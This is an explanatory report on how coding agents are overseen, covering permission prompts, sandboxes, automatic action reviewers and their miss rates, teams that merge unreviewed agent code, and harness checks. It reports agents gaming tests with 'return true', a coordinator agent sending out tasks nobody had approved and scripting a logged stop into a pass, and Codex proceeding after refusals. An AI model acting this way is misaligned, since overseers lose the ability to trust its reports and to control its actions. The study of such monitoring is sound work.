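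The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers missed more than 80% at the start. They had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Many may also not have understood what they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script by name looks routine whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise found that the prompts people see most, which show a single line of raw command, are the least informative.

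These are separate faults. Showing fewer prompts addresses fatigue, while clearer prompts help users who are still paying attention. Users engage with requests they can judge. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but very few permission prompts, partly because a plan gives an engineer more to disagree with.

A high approval rate need not come from fatigue, either. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it.

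One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is for agents to ask permission only for actions that matter. A sandbox lets an agent act freely inside a boundary and ask only when it needs to cross it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing in the company's own use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that agents in Cursor's sandbox stop 40% less often than those outside it. It adds that approval fatigue gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once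 and has to switch between their prompts.

Both figures measure interruptions, not accidents. A sandbox should still reduce harm, but only from the actions it covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the agent's file tools and any connected outside servers run directly on the user's machine. A developer who assumes from the word "sandbox" that everything is covered has the kind of misunderstanding that Yan found in 17 episodes. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine covers the file tools and servers too, but takes more setup.

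Automatic approval goes further and replaces the person with a model. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works with the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a person, and denied seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its task and 99.3% of those prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack.

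Anthropic's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without review and sends most other actions to a classifier. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring toward blocking, and a slower pass then reviews the flagged actions using written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it to allow a bad command. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

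On 10,000 real actions by employees, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. When Anthropic published these figures in March 2026, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully checking every action by hand. To justify making the mode the default in August, it instead compared the mode with the average user clicking through prompts.

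That case included evidence from real use as well as from the paid testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

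Independent results are much worse. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three products on 372 cases each. Some cases contained planted instructions. Others were routine chores, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, where the difficulty is telling which targets the user meant. Claude Code's checker let through 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions it judged (54%), Codex's let through 78 of 84 (93%), and that of Alibaba's Qwen Code let through 28 of 35 (80%). The three checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions.

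These numbers don't really contradict the makers' figures, because the study tested something harder. OpenAI's tests centred on serious or irreversible harm, which is easier to recognise than the wrong choice among several similar branches. The study also had Codex seek approval for commands inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would not normally be involved, and 24 actions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, Anthropic found the same weakness in the cases its own checker missed. The checker can identify what an action does but misjudges whether the user asked for it, which a person is best placed to decide.

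Automatic approval is spreading regardless. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. Many users had written rules that let the agent run any script without asking. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, so that the commands go through the classifier. This is safer, but users can no longer tell from their settings file which rules apply.

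Both companies warn that their reviewers are not guarantees, and Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they will. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types. They might review actions more closely if prompts were rare and showed what would change, but the paper lists both ideas as hypotheses for future studies.

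## Products built without hand-written code or human code review

Reading a code change takes far more attention than reading a permission prompt, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. A few teams have therefore stopped requiring human review before merging code, and rely on agents, tests and automatic rules instead.

In the best-known case, the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo banned hand-written code from a new product, as he describes in *Harness engineering* (2026). The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this work, and the team has since grown to seven. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and continuous integration settings. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand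 would have taken about ten times as long.

ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) describes the product, a desktop application, as an agent for analysing data. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used it by February, and some people outside the company were testing an early version. The million lines include documentation and internal tools, so the application itself has fewer.

### When human review stopped

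At first, people reviewed the code. In his April 2026 London talk *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo recalled that pull requests stayed open too long waiting for someone to review them. Each engineer was producing three to five a day, many of them large. The longer one stayed open, the more likely it was to conflict with someone else's change to the same code. According to an interview Tessl published as *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the problem became acute when the third engineer joined and changes began arriving faster than the team could review them.

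Human review was optional by February 2026, though no source gives a date for when it stopped being compulsory. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," Lopopolo wrote. In Latent Space's podcast *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, recorded the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, he said that by then most human review happened after the merge.

The "0% human review" in the podcast's full title is an exaggeration. Lopopolo told the hosts that he sometimes glanced at a diff before approving it. A person also had to start each release and approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, before the app went to users. ZenML adds that people reviewed complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between parts of the program.

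These remaining checks make the experiment less radical than it sounds. The team released a desktop app in batches, so someone reading the code after a merge could still catch a bad change before it reached users. A website that deploys every merged change within minutes leaves little time for that. Lopopolo cautioned on the podcast that he had started with an empty repository and that the approach might not apply generally.

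### The argument for merging first

Lopopolo argues that human attention is scarcer than code. When agents can fix a mistake in minutes, he says, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He concedes that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes slowly.

Lopopolo also thinks that review comments are a poor way to enforce standards, because each comment corrects one pull request and the same mistake returns in the next. He told the London audience that in his own career, when a network request with no time limit caused an outage, he would add the limit, merge the fix and think no more about it. A program that inspects every network request would also catch the next one that lacks a limit.

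On the podcast, he compared himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who can't read every change and instead samples the code after it is in place to see where teams are struggling. The comparison leaves out that in most organisations of that size, another engineer has already read each change. Also, while a clumsy function is easy to fix after the merge, a change that leaks customer records or deletes a database may do permanent damage once it runs.

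### What took the reviewer's place

Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file, which crowded the task out of the model's input and soon went out of date. The team then cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of designs, plans, product requirements and known weaknesses. Agents can't see decisions that engineers made in a chat or a meeting, so the team records those in the folder too. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and properly linked, and an agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

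The team turned its most important rules into linters, programs that check source code for violations without running it. Each area of the app has a fixed set of layers, running from data types to the user interface, and the linters reject code unless its dependencies on other layers run in one permitted direction. Other automatic checks require a standard format for logs and limit files to 350 lines, so that an agent can read a whole file without filling up its input. The team also writes its own error messages, which explain how to fix the problem, so an agent receives the relevant rule just after breaking it, even if the harness has dropped earlier instructions from the model's input.

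Codex can also run the product. Each change gets its own copy of the app, which the agent can operate through Chrome's developer tools, taking screenshots and inspecting the page. It can also search that copy's logs and timing data, so it can check whether it has met a request such as making the app start in under 800 milliseconds. When it fixes a bug, it can reproduce the fault, record a video of it, change the code, then operate the app again and record a second video showing the repair. Lopopolo says single runs often last more than six hours.

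The agent then reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it, revising until they approve it. Some of these reviewers specialise in areas such as security or reliability and compare every new version with the team's documents. At first the revisions sometimes failed to converge because the coding agent tried to satisfy every comment. So the team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and raise only the more serious problems, and allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject feedback.

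Those changes let the pull requests proceed but weakened the review. The reviewing agents have instructions to favour approval, and the agent under review can overrule them. If both run on the same model, they may also overlook the same mistakes. Lopopolo does not report how many real defects the reviewers catch, which a team would need to know before relying on them in place of a person.

The code still deteriorated, because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote a set of "golden principles", such as using shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time. Background agents now search for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in under a minute. According to Tessl, people rate the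 proposed fixes, and the agents use those ratings on the next run.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to a company's systems, set a stricter rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team he formed as the company's chief technology officer in July 2025. Its members must not write or review code. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for, has "room for improvement".

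Without human reviewers, the team needed another way to know whether the software worked. It tried ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts to pass them. McCarthy's example is `return true`, a line of code that reports success whatever the input.

Suppose a function decides whether someone may open a document, and the only test checks that a manager can. A function that always returns `true` passes this test but lets everyone in. More tests would help, but an agent that can read them can write code that handles only those cases. If it can edit them, it can also change a test to match faulty code.

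McCarthy's team therefore wrote what it calls scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the code that the agents work on. In the document example, a scenario might close a contractor's account in the morning and have the contractor try to open the document that afternoon. An agent that has never seen this scenario can't write a special case for it, so its best chance of passing is to implement the access rule correctly. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to find out whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples.

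A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The team uses this measure instead of a simple pass or fail because much of its software contains agents and may behave differently each time. This makes sense for a tool that drafts text, but it is worrying for access control, where a score of 99% could mean that one attempt in a hundred lets the wrong person in.

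### Simulated copies of outside services

The team was building a product to manage permissions across services run by other companies. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, wrote that security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed model output. He had visited the team in October 2025, and he later came to read less of his own agents' code.

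Running thousands of scenarios against the real services would have exceeded their usage limits and might have looked like an attack, so the team had agents build working imitations of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages employee logins. Willison explains that the agents received a service's public technical documentation and wrote a small program that answered requests as the service would. StrongDM could then run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live system.

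A copy of a service is only useful if it behaves like the original. If one agent misreads Slack's documentation while building the copy, and another misreads it the same way while building the product, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real Slack. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, partly addressed this problem by making them work with popular libraries that developers already use to connect to the real services. StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries, so the libraries provide an independent check on the copies.

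If an agent learns after every attempt which hidden scenarios it failed, it can gradually adjust the code to pass them without reading them. The team would need to add new scenarios or keep some for a final check. Somebody also has to think of the scenarios. Engineers porting an existing program to another language can reuse the original's tests, but a new product has no existing tests to show what correct behaviour looks like.

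### Böckeler's objection

Six days after OpenAI published Lopopolo's article, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, raised the same question about his team's product in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She welcomed the detail about linters and documentation but thought that all the measures served the internal quality of the code, and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" was missing. A program can have well-ordered layers and up-to-date documents and still charge a customer the wrong amount. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler has since developed a fuller model of what a harness should check.

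Her objection is slightly overstated, because the article describes an agent that reproduces a bug and films the repair, which is a way of checking behaviour. But the agent chooses what to try and film, so the video shows only a case it has already thought of. Lopopolo describes nothing like StrongDM's hidden scenarios, which would test the work against expectations the coding agent had not seen.

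Lopopolo does not seem to have answered Böckeler directly, but he came closest in his April talk, when he described his team's quality assurance plans. An engineer with a good sense of the product wrote instructions for making these plans, which require a list of the app's features and the main things people do with it. The team now expects a plan for every change that users will notice. The plan specifies which screenshots or videos should accompany the pull request, and a reviewing agent checks them against the plan.

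In the Q&A after the talk, Lopopolo also said that checks of the finished app were weak at first because the agents lacked the tools and instructions to download, launch and inspect it. This supports Böckeler's criticism, at least for the early period. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, a later account by his colleagues (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), also describes adding end-to-end tests and smoke tests over time, after agents had sometimes produced work that "completely missed the mark".

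### Was it ten times faster?

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the same code by hand. He does not explain how he arrived at this figure, and nobody tried writing the code by hand. Taken literally, the estimate means that the same team would have needed about 50 months.

A human team would probably not have written the same code, though. Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries that a human team would have used as they were. The app also has 750 separate packages. Lopopolo compares this structure to that of a 10,000-engineer organisation and says he adopted it partly to keep agents from interfering with one another. Counting the time needed to type all this by hand makes the saving look larger. A more useful comparison would be with engineers who build an equally good product using coding agents but review the code before merging, because it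 would separate the effect of removing review from the effect of using agents.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. If the five months include that period, the rest of the work must have gone about 14 times faster than by hand to produce the overall figure. That is possible, since the team was building tools that helped later, but it makes the lack of a method behind the overall estimate matter even more.

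The later productivity figures are inconclusive. Tessl reports that output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5. But the February article gave the average as 3.5 per engineer per day, and Lopopolo repeated that figure on the podcast. The daily figure fits the other numbers better. The team merged 1,500 pull requests in five months, or about 70 a week in total, which would have taken 20 engineers at 3.5 a week each. If the starting point was 3.5 a day, the rise to 70 a week is fourfold, not twentyfold. Some of the increase may also be small repairs that background agents propose, so the amount of useful software may have risen less than fourfold.

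### Defects, understanding and cost

Neither team has published a defect rate, so readers can't tell whether their checks work as well as human review. Lopopolo mentions performance problems among the app's first dozen users but gives no count of bugs, outages or security flaws. McCarthy reports neither satisfaction scores nor the number of customers using the factory's software. StrongDM did release some of its work for others to inspect, including cxdb, a system of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversations. Its other release, a coding agent called Attractor, contained no code, only three specification files for another agent to turn into a program.

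Better evidence of comprehension debt comes from OpenAI. Lopopolo admitted on the podcast that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the program that connects Codex to the running app, and Lopopolo didn't notice for about three weeks. He tells this as a success story because the agent adapted and his own work continued uninterrupted, but it also means the head of the experiment did not know how an important tool worked. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to share what has changed, which adds up to more than five working hours a day for seven people. Lopopolo says nobody knows how the structure of a fully agent-written program will hold up over several years.

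The claim about speed also leaves out cost. Lopopolo has called it borderline "negligent" to use fewer than a billion tokens a day. Latent Space's hosts estimated that a billion tokens cost $2,000 to $3,000, depending on how much text the provider can reuse from earlier requests. OpenAI's engineers have no usage limits, so they can run several agents on the same problem without worrying about the bill. Willison calculated that StrongDM's target of $1,000 a day would come to $20,000 a month per engineer. He said the methods interested him far less at that price, and that he had plenty of room to experiment on a $200-a-month plan.

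### What the teams have reported since

OpenAI's team found that even without compulsory code review, people were still the bottleneck. Most engineers could manage three to five Codex sessions before switching between them became painful. In response, the team built Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts any agent that stalls. OpenAI had already published Symphony's specification when Lopopolo recorded the podcast. In an April 2026 post about Symphony, Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests in the first three weeks. They do not say how many teams saw this increase or how many pull requests those teams merged before.

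With Symphony, people review the results of each task, though they may look only at what the software does and never open the code. A product manager can request a feature and receive a video of it working in the real app. If the result is wrong, someone can move the task to a status called "Rework", and the agent discards its attempt and starts again. Symphony also depends on the preparation described in Lopopolo's article: linters, documents and tests. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the system's creator describes trying it on a simple to-do app with none of that preparation. The agents kept breaking one another's work, and the result was "total chaos". He was testing how much load Symphony could handle, not running a controlled comparison, but the failure suggests that adding more agents does not replace the preparation.

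On 5 March, Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that Delinea had bought StrongDM, another company that sells access controls. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for "AI Software Factories". The product uses the keys to prove that a verified person authorised an agent's actions.

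Lawyers had already asked who would be responsible for software that nobody had read. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School commentary published in February 2026, argued that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Delinea and Yubico's product could help an investigator find the person who authorised an agent's work, but that person may not know what the code does, especially in a factory whose rules forbid human review.

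## Thoughtworks' model of guides and sensors

Böckeler had objected in an early memo that the OpenAI team's checks kept the code tidy but didn't show that the program did what its users needed. In April 2026 she replaced the memo with *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, a general model of how to check a coding agent's work. Her full-time job at Thoughtworks is to study how AI changes software delivery, and the consultancy also advises clients on this subject. She said on Thoughtworks' podcast that she was mostly looking for words to describe what teams were already doing.

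Her model covers the part of the harness that a team builds for its own project, on top of the prompts and tools included in a product such as Claude Code. It addresses code quality, so a team still needs separate limits on what the agent can access.

### Two ways to steer, two ways to run a check

A guide steers the agent before it acts, for example by describing the project's coding conventions. A sensor checks the result afterwards and reports to the agent, which can correct itself before a person looks at the code. Böckeler thinks a team needs both, because without guides the agent keeps repeating the same mistakes, and without sensors the team never finds out whether its rules worked.

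Guides and sensors can each be computational or inferential. A computational control is ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, usually within seconds. An inferential control depends on a language model's judgement. It is slower, costs more and may give a different answer on the next run, but it can assess things that are hard to express as a fixed rule, such as whether a solution is needlessly complicated.

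| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide** (before the agent acts) | Codemod, a program that makes the same kind of change across many files | Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md |
| **Sensor** (after the agent acts) | Linter; type checker, which finds values of the wrong kind, such as text where the code needs a number | Review agent |

Computational guides are the least familiar of the four kinds. For example, when a new version of a library changes how programs must call it, a codemod might make 80% or 90% of the edits, leaving the model only the cases that need interpretation.

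Tests don't fit neatly into the table. Böckeler calls those written by a model "half inferential in computational clothing". They pass or fail like any other computational check, but their criteria for passing also come from the model.

Some controls take longer to run than others, so Böckeler spreads them over the life of a change. Linters and quick tests can run before the agent commits anything. Slower checks can run after the merge, and some, such as a search for unused code, can run on a schedule. A sensor only reports to the agent, so to enforce a rule, the team also has to set up continuous integration to reject code that breaks it.

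### From a repeated mistake to a lint rule

Böckeler says that when a problem keeps occurring, the developer should improve the guides and sensors as well as fix the code. One rule in her test application shows how this can work.

The application's server code has layers. Files in the `clients` folder fetch data from outside systems such as Google Chat. Files in the `services` folder, a layer above, call the clients and combine the data they return. If a client imports code from a service, the dependency runs the wrong way, and a change to how the application combines data could break how it fetches data.

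If an agent makes this mistake several times, the developer might first add a line to AGENTS.md saying "Code in `clients` must not import from `services`." That will probably prevent some violations, but the rest will go unnoticed until someone reads the imports.

The next step is to turn the instruction into a rule that software checks. Böckeler had an agent help her configure dependency-cruiser, a tool that examines which files import which. Her rule reports an error whenever a non-test file in `clients` imports one from `services`. Like Lopopolo's team, she wrote an error message to help the agent fix the problem. The message states that clients "must not depend on the orchestration layer above them", then lists the layers in order and describes what a service should do.

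According to *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), her account of the trial, the agent broke the layering rules a handful of times and corrected itself after reading the messages. She also had to require every new file to go in one of the planned folders, because an agent could otherwise create a folder that no rule covered. The tool checks only imports, file names and folders, so an agent could still pass the check by copying a service's code into a client instead of importing it.

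Once the rule works, the team may be able to delete the instruction. When asked on the podcast for one thing listeners could do on Monday, Böckeler told them to think about cutting their markdown files by half. She suspects teams using weaker models might want some instructions back, because those models would set off the sensors more often.

### Maintainability, architecture and behaviour

Böckeler divides what a harness should check into three categories. Maintainability, meaning how easily and safely people or agents can change the code later, is the easiest to check because programmers have decades of tools for it. Computational sensors reliably find duplicated code, overly complex functions and code that no test runs. Review agents can catch some subtler faults, such as two functions that do the same job in different ways, but they are too expensive to run on every commit. Neither reliably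 detects when an agent has misdiagnosed a bug, misunderstood its instructions or added a feature nobody needed.

Architectural fitness covers properties of the whole system, such as speed and how easily engineers can trace a fault. A guide might set a maximum load time for a page, and a performance test would then show the agent whether its change had made the page slower. The team has to decide what it wants from the system, but once it has a measurable target, ordinary software can do much of the checking.

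Correct behaviour is the hardest to ensure, because no general tool can determine what a particular program is for. Böckeler says most people who give agents a lot of freedom write a specification, check that the tests the agent wrote pass and cover enough of the code, and then try the program by hand. She thinks they trust the agent's tests too much.

If a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, an agent might misread this as £50 or more, write the code that way and add a test that expects free delivery at exactly £50. The linter would find nothing wrong, the test would pass and every line would be covered. A review agent might notice the error, but only if it has the original requirement and reads it differently from the first agent. If the person who wrote the specification never decided what happens at exactly £50, no sensor can determine the correct behaviour.

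In a July 2026 interview on the software engineering podcast SE Radio, Böckeler called the correctness of tests "a largely unsolved problem". She said a single method is unlikely to solve it, because a program that answers requests from other software needs different tests from one with a graphical interface.

### Sensors on a real codebase

Böckeler tried the easiest category first. She used an internal dashboard that shows community managers how people use their chat spaces. She had agents rebuild it from scratch in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. She gave them almost no written guidance about code quality, to see what sensors achieved alone.

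She started with the linter ESLint. Agents tend to write long files, long functions and functions with too many inputs or branches. ESLint's default settings did not limit any of these, so she set the limits herself. She also rewrote some of the messages so that the agent would use judgement. If a function was too long, the agent should consider splitting it, but could raise the limit slightly for that function if splitting made no sense. The exceptions stayed visible in the code, and she found them a good place to start her own review.

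The agent often raised the limit on one measure, cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), instead of improving the code. When Böckeler pressed it, the agent suggested good ways to simplify the functions. She later found that she had written no custom message for that rule, so nothing told the agent that exceptions should be rare. This suggests that the wording of the messages matters, though she did not test it by adding the message and repeating the work.

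The limits on length had a worse side effect. The agent met them by splitting the screens into smaller and smaller components, which then had to pass eight or ten values down through several layers, though most of the components didn't use those values. The limits were meant to simplify the code, but they shortened the files without making the code as a whole any simpler.

Sensors that looked across files gave mixed results. Böckeler had an agent build a tool to count the connections between files, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to report on the numbers. Its report flagged a central file that she had created on purpose and a shared data format that is common in such applications. The same model did much better when it read the code directly, using detailed review instructions based on the work of Vlad Khononov, who wrote a book on the subject. It found three nearly identical route files, a page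 that reimplemented something two other pages already shared, and a piece of login code in a place where a developer could easily miss it. The review also identified the cause of a problem she had already noticed. A change to how users pick a date range had touched more than 40 files because each level of the program repeated the same inputs. A second run found an issue the first missed.

She also used mutation testing to check how well the agent's tests would detect later mistakes. This method introduces small faults into the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they have missed the fault. The coverage report for one file showed that tests ran 100% of its statements, but they missed 13 of the faults. The file had no tests of its own, and its code ran only as part of a broad test of the whole application, which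 didn't check what that code produced.

Böckeler does not report any findings from the type checker, the security scanner Semgrep, or GitLeaks, which looks for exposed passwords. Her trial involved one developer and one small application, so it does not show how much the sensors improved the code overall. A promotional summary from Thoughtworks describes the experiment as a test of an agent with and without sensors, and gives rising test coverage as an example of improvement. Her written account contains no such comparison, and her mutation testing results show why coverage is a poor measure of quality.

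A person still had to judge the agent's exceptions, push it towards better designs and decide which connections between files were reasonable. Böckeler also tested the application by hand, and she did not address whether the agent's tests described the right behaviour. In the SE Radio interview, she said she decides how closely to review a change by asking how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and how easily she would notice it. A linter and a weekly design review are enough for her for some uses, but she still wants to read everything for others.

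### Specification-driven development and a gated workflow

Many teams put more effort into guides than Böckeler did. In specification-driven development, developers and agents write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before any code, then work from these documents rather than from the chat. Tools for this include GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites interviews and repository data suggesting that practitioners consider agents more reliable with this method, but that planning and review take more work. It adds that most of the evidence comes from companies selling the tools.

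Abdo and Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, studied their own version for Claude Code. Work passes through six stages: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user must approve each document before the next stage begins. A read-only reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. During execution, a coordinating agent gives each task to a separate executor agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinator compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds a change that no task declared, it is supposed to stop.

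The study covers nine pieces of work, called features, in seven projects. The agents finished every planned task for five features, and four features reached the archive stage. Overall, the agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

On first review, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Its 111 reports contained 75 blocking findings, most commonly technical claims without evidence, vague criteria for success and checks that nobody could run as written. Catching these before an agent starts work is useful if the findings were right, but Abdo and Brom did not verify them. Only five of the 111 reports listed no defects, although the reviewer's instructions described finding none as the usual result. All four projects were producing books or research writing, so the figures don't show how well the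 reviewer would catch defects in plans for software.

Abdo and Brom give less evidence about the human approvals, because they don't count the defects that users caught at each gate. The gate failed in one case, when the coordinator asked whether to replace some figures in a book and took an ambiguous reply as consent. It added four tasks to a list that the authors had already approved. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the coordinator edited them and sent them out within two minutes. The authors later had the replacement reversed.

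The executors mostly kept to their assigned files. The coordinator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and six of those came from a program syncing the folder with cloud storage. One came from an executor, which left temporary files behind after running an extra check. The coordinator stopped as instructed in only four of the 11 cases. In another, it logged a stop and then ran a script to change the entry to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived.

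Comparing two lists of files is a computational check, and software could have done it without a model. Here, a model ran the comparison, interpreted the result and decided whether to continue. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the check and the decision to stop into software that the model can't override, though they did not test this. They cite another study in which agents worked in loops with limits stated only in the prompt, and one loop ran 67 times despite a limit of 30.

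The study's main weakness, which Abdo and Brom acknowledge, is that they designed the workflow, were its only users and studied their own projects, including the paper itself. Claude Code did the analysis under their direction, using logs it had written, and no second person checked how it classified the events. Separate agent sessions reviewed the manuscript and found claims that the data did not support, which Abdo and Brom corrected, but those reviewers were also models. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the workflow kept the number of stray edits low. The embarrassing episodes are probably more trustworthy than the reassuring totals, because neither the researchers nor the agent had an obvious reason to invent them.

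### Who maintains the harness?

Teams have to maintain their guides and sensors. An out-of-date instruction can do harm. Abdo and Brom cite 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which, without a correction, about 90% of the agents' choices followed a stale instruction file over the existing code. Sensors are also hard to evaluate, because if one never reports a problem, the code may be good or the sensor may be useless. Böckeler also concedes that old, tangled codebases need a harness most and are the hardest places to build one.

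A harness can take a lot of work. Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks, in a post on *Recent Changes* (2026), the news page of Martin Fowler's website, describes a team that spent a week building an airline application without writing any code by hand. The team members estimated that they spent about a third of their time on the harness and the rest at a whiteboard. The application ran, but its automatic checks failed so often that Laycock worried people would start ignoring them. On the same page, Fowler quotes the engineer Cindy Sridharan, who uses 70% of her daily tokens to verify changes and 20% to 30% to create them. By contrast, Böckeler's scheduled reviews helped her keep the dashboard running on about half an hour a week, but it is a small application with few users.

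Adding sensors can also create more contradictions between them. If Böckeler added a rule against chains of tiny components while keeping her limits on file length, the agent might split a component to satisfy one rule, then merge it again to satisfy the other. She has not seen this happen, but each new set of rules she added flagged more supposed problems, some important and some irrelevant, and she worries that agents will respond with needless rewrites. She doubts that anyone yet knows how consistently agents can decide which of two rules matters more in a particular case, as a person can.

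### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

The most serious objection concerns tests, since they are the main sensor for behaviour. In *Tests as data* (2026), Böckeler's colleague Matteo Vaccari reports interviews with 26 Thoughtworks developers at an organisation that relied heavily on coding agents. They consistently told him they had little trust in their tests. Even if they reviewed a test when the agent first wrote it, the agent might rewrite it later while adding something else.

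Reviewing every test is also unrealistic. Lamb (2026), in *Transcript Testing*, describes one change to Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, that came with about 400 lines of tests. He suspects that reviewers often skim or skip tests like these, and admits that he sometimes does so himself.

Some developers tell the agent to practise test-driven development, which means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. People use this method to think through what the program should do. In *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), Böckeler tested whether it helps an agent working alone. She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve small programming tasks with and without the instruction, in five batches, and had Claude Opus 4.8 rank the results without being told which were which. The test-first solutions did slightly worse overall, and their tests were no better at detecting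 deliberate faults. The sample was tiny and a model did the judging, so this doesn't show that the method is harmful. But writing the tests first can't correct a misunderstanding that affects both the tests and the code.

Vaccari proposes making the important tests short enough for people to read, by keeping the inputs and expected results in data files, separate from the code that runs them. *Approved Fixtures*, a published pattern that Böckeler says some of her colleagues use with good results, is similar. A person reviews the test-running code once, and after that reviews only the new examples. For the shop, the file might contain three rows, with order totals of £49.99, £50.00 and £50.01 and the delivery charge for each. Anyone who knows the shop's policy could see that the second row is wrong without reading any code. It is also easier to stop an agent from editing a data file than to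 work out which of its changes to hundreds of lines of test code altered what the tests check.

This approach suits programs with clear inputs and outputs, and is harder to apply to a complicated screen. It also depends on someone thinking to include the £50.00 row.

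## The port of Bun to Rust and the role of existing tests

Engineers who move a working program to another language rarely have to decide what it should do. If a shop's old program charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50, the new one should too, and anyone can check by running both. An agent can therefore test its own work thousands of times without asking a person.

The best-documented case is Bun, a toolkit that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised Claude while it moved about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which has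 employed him since it bought Bun in December 2025.

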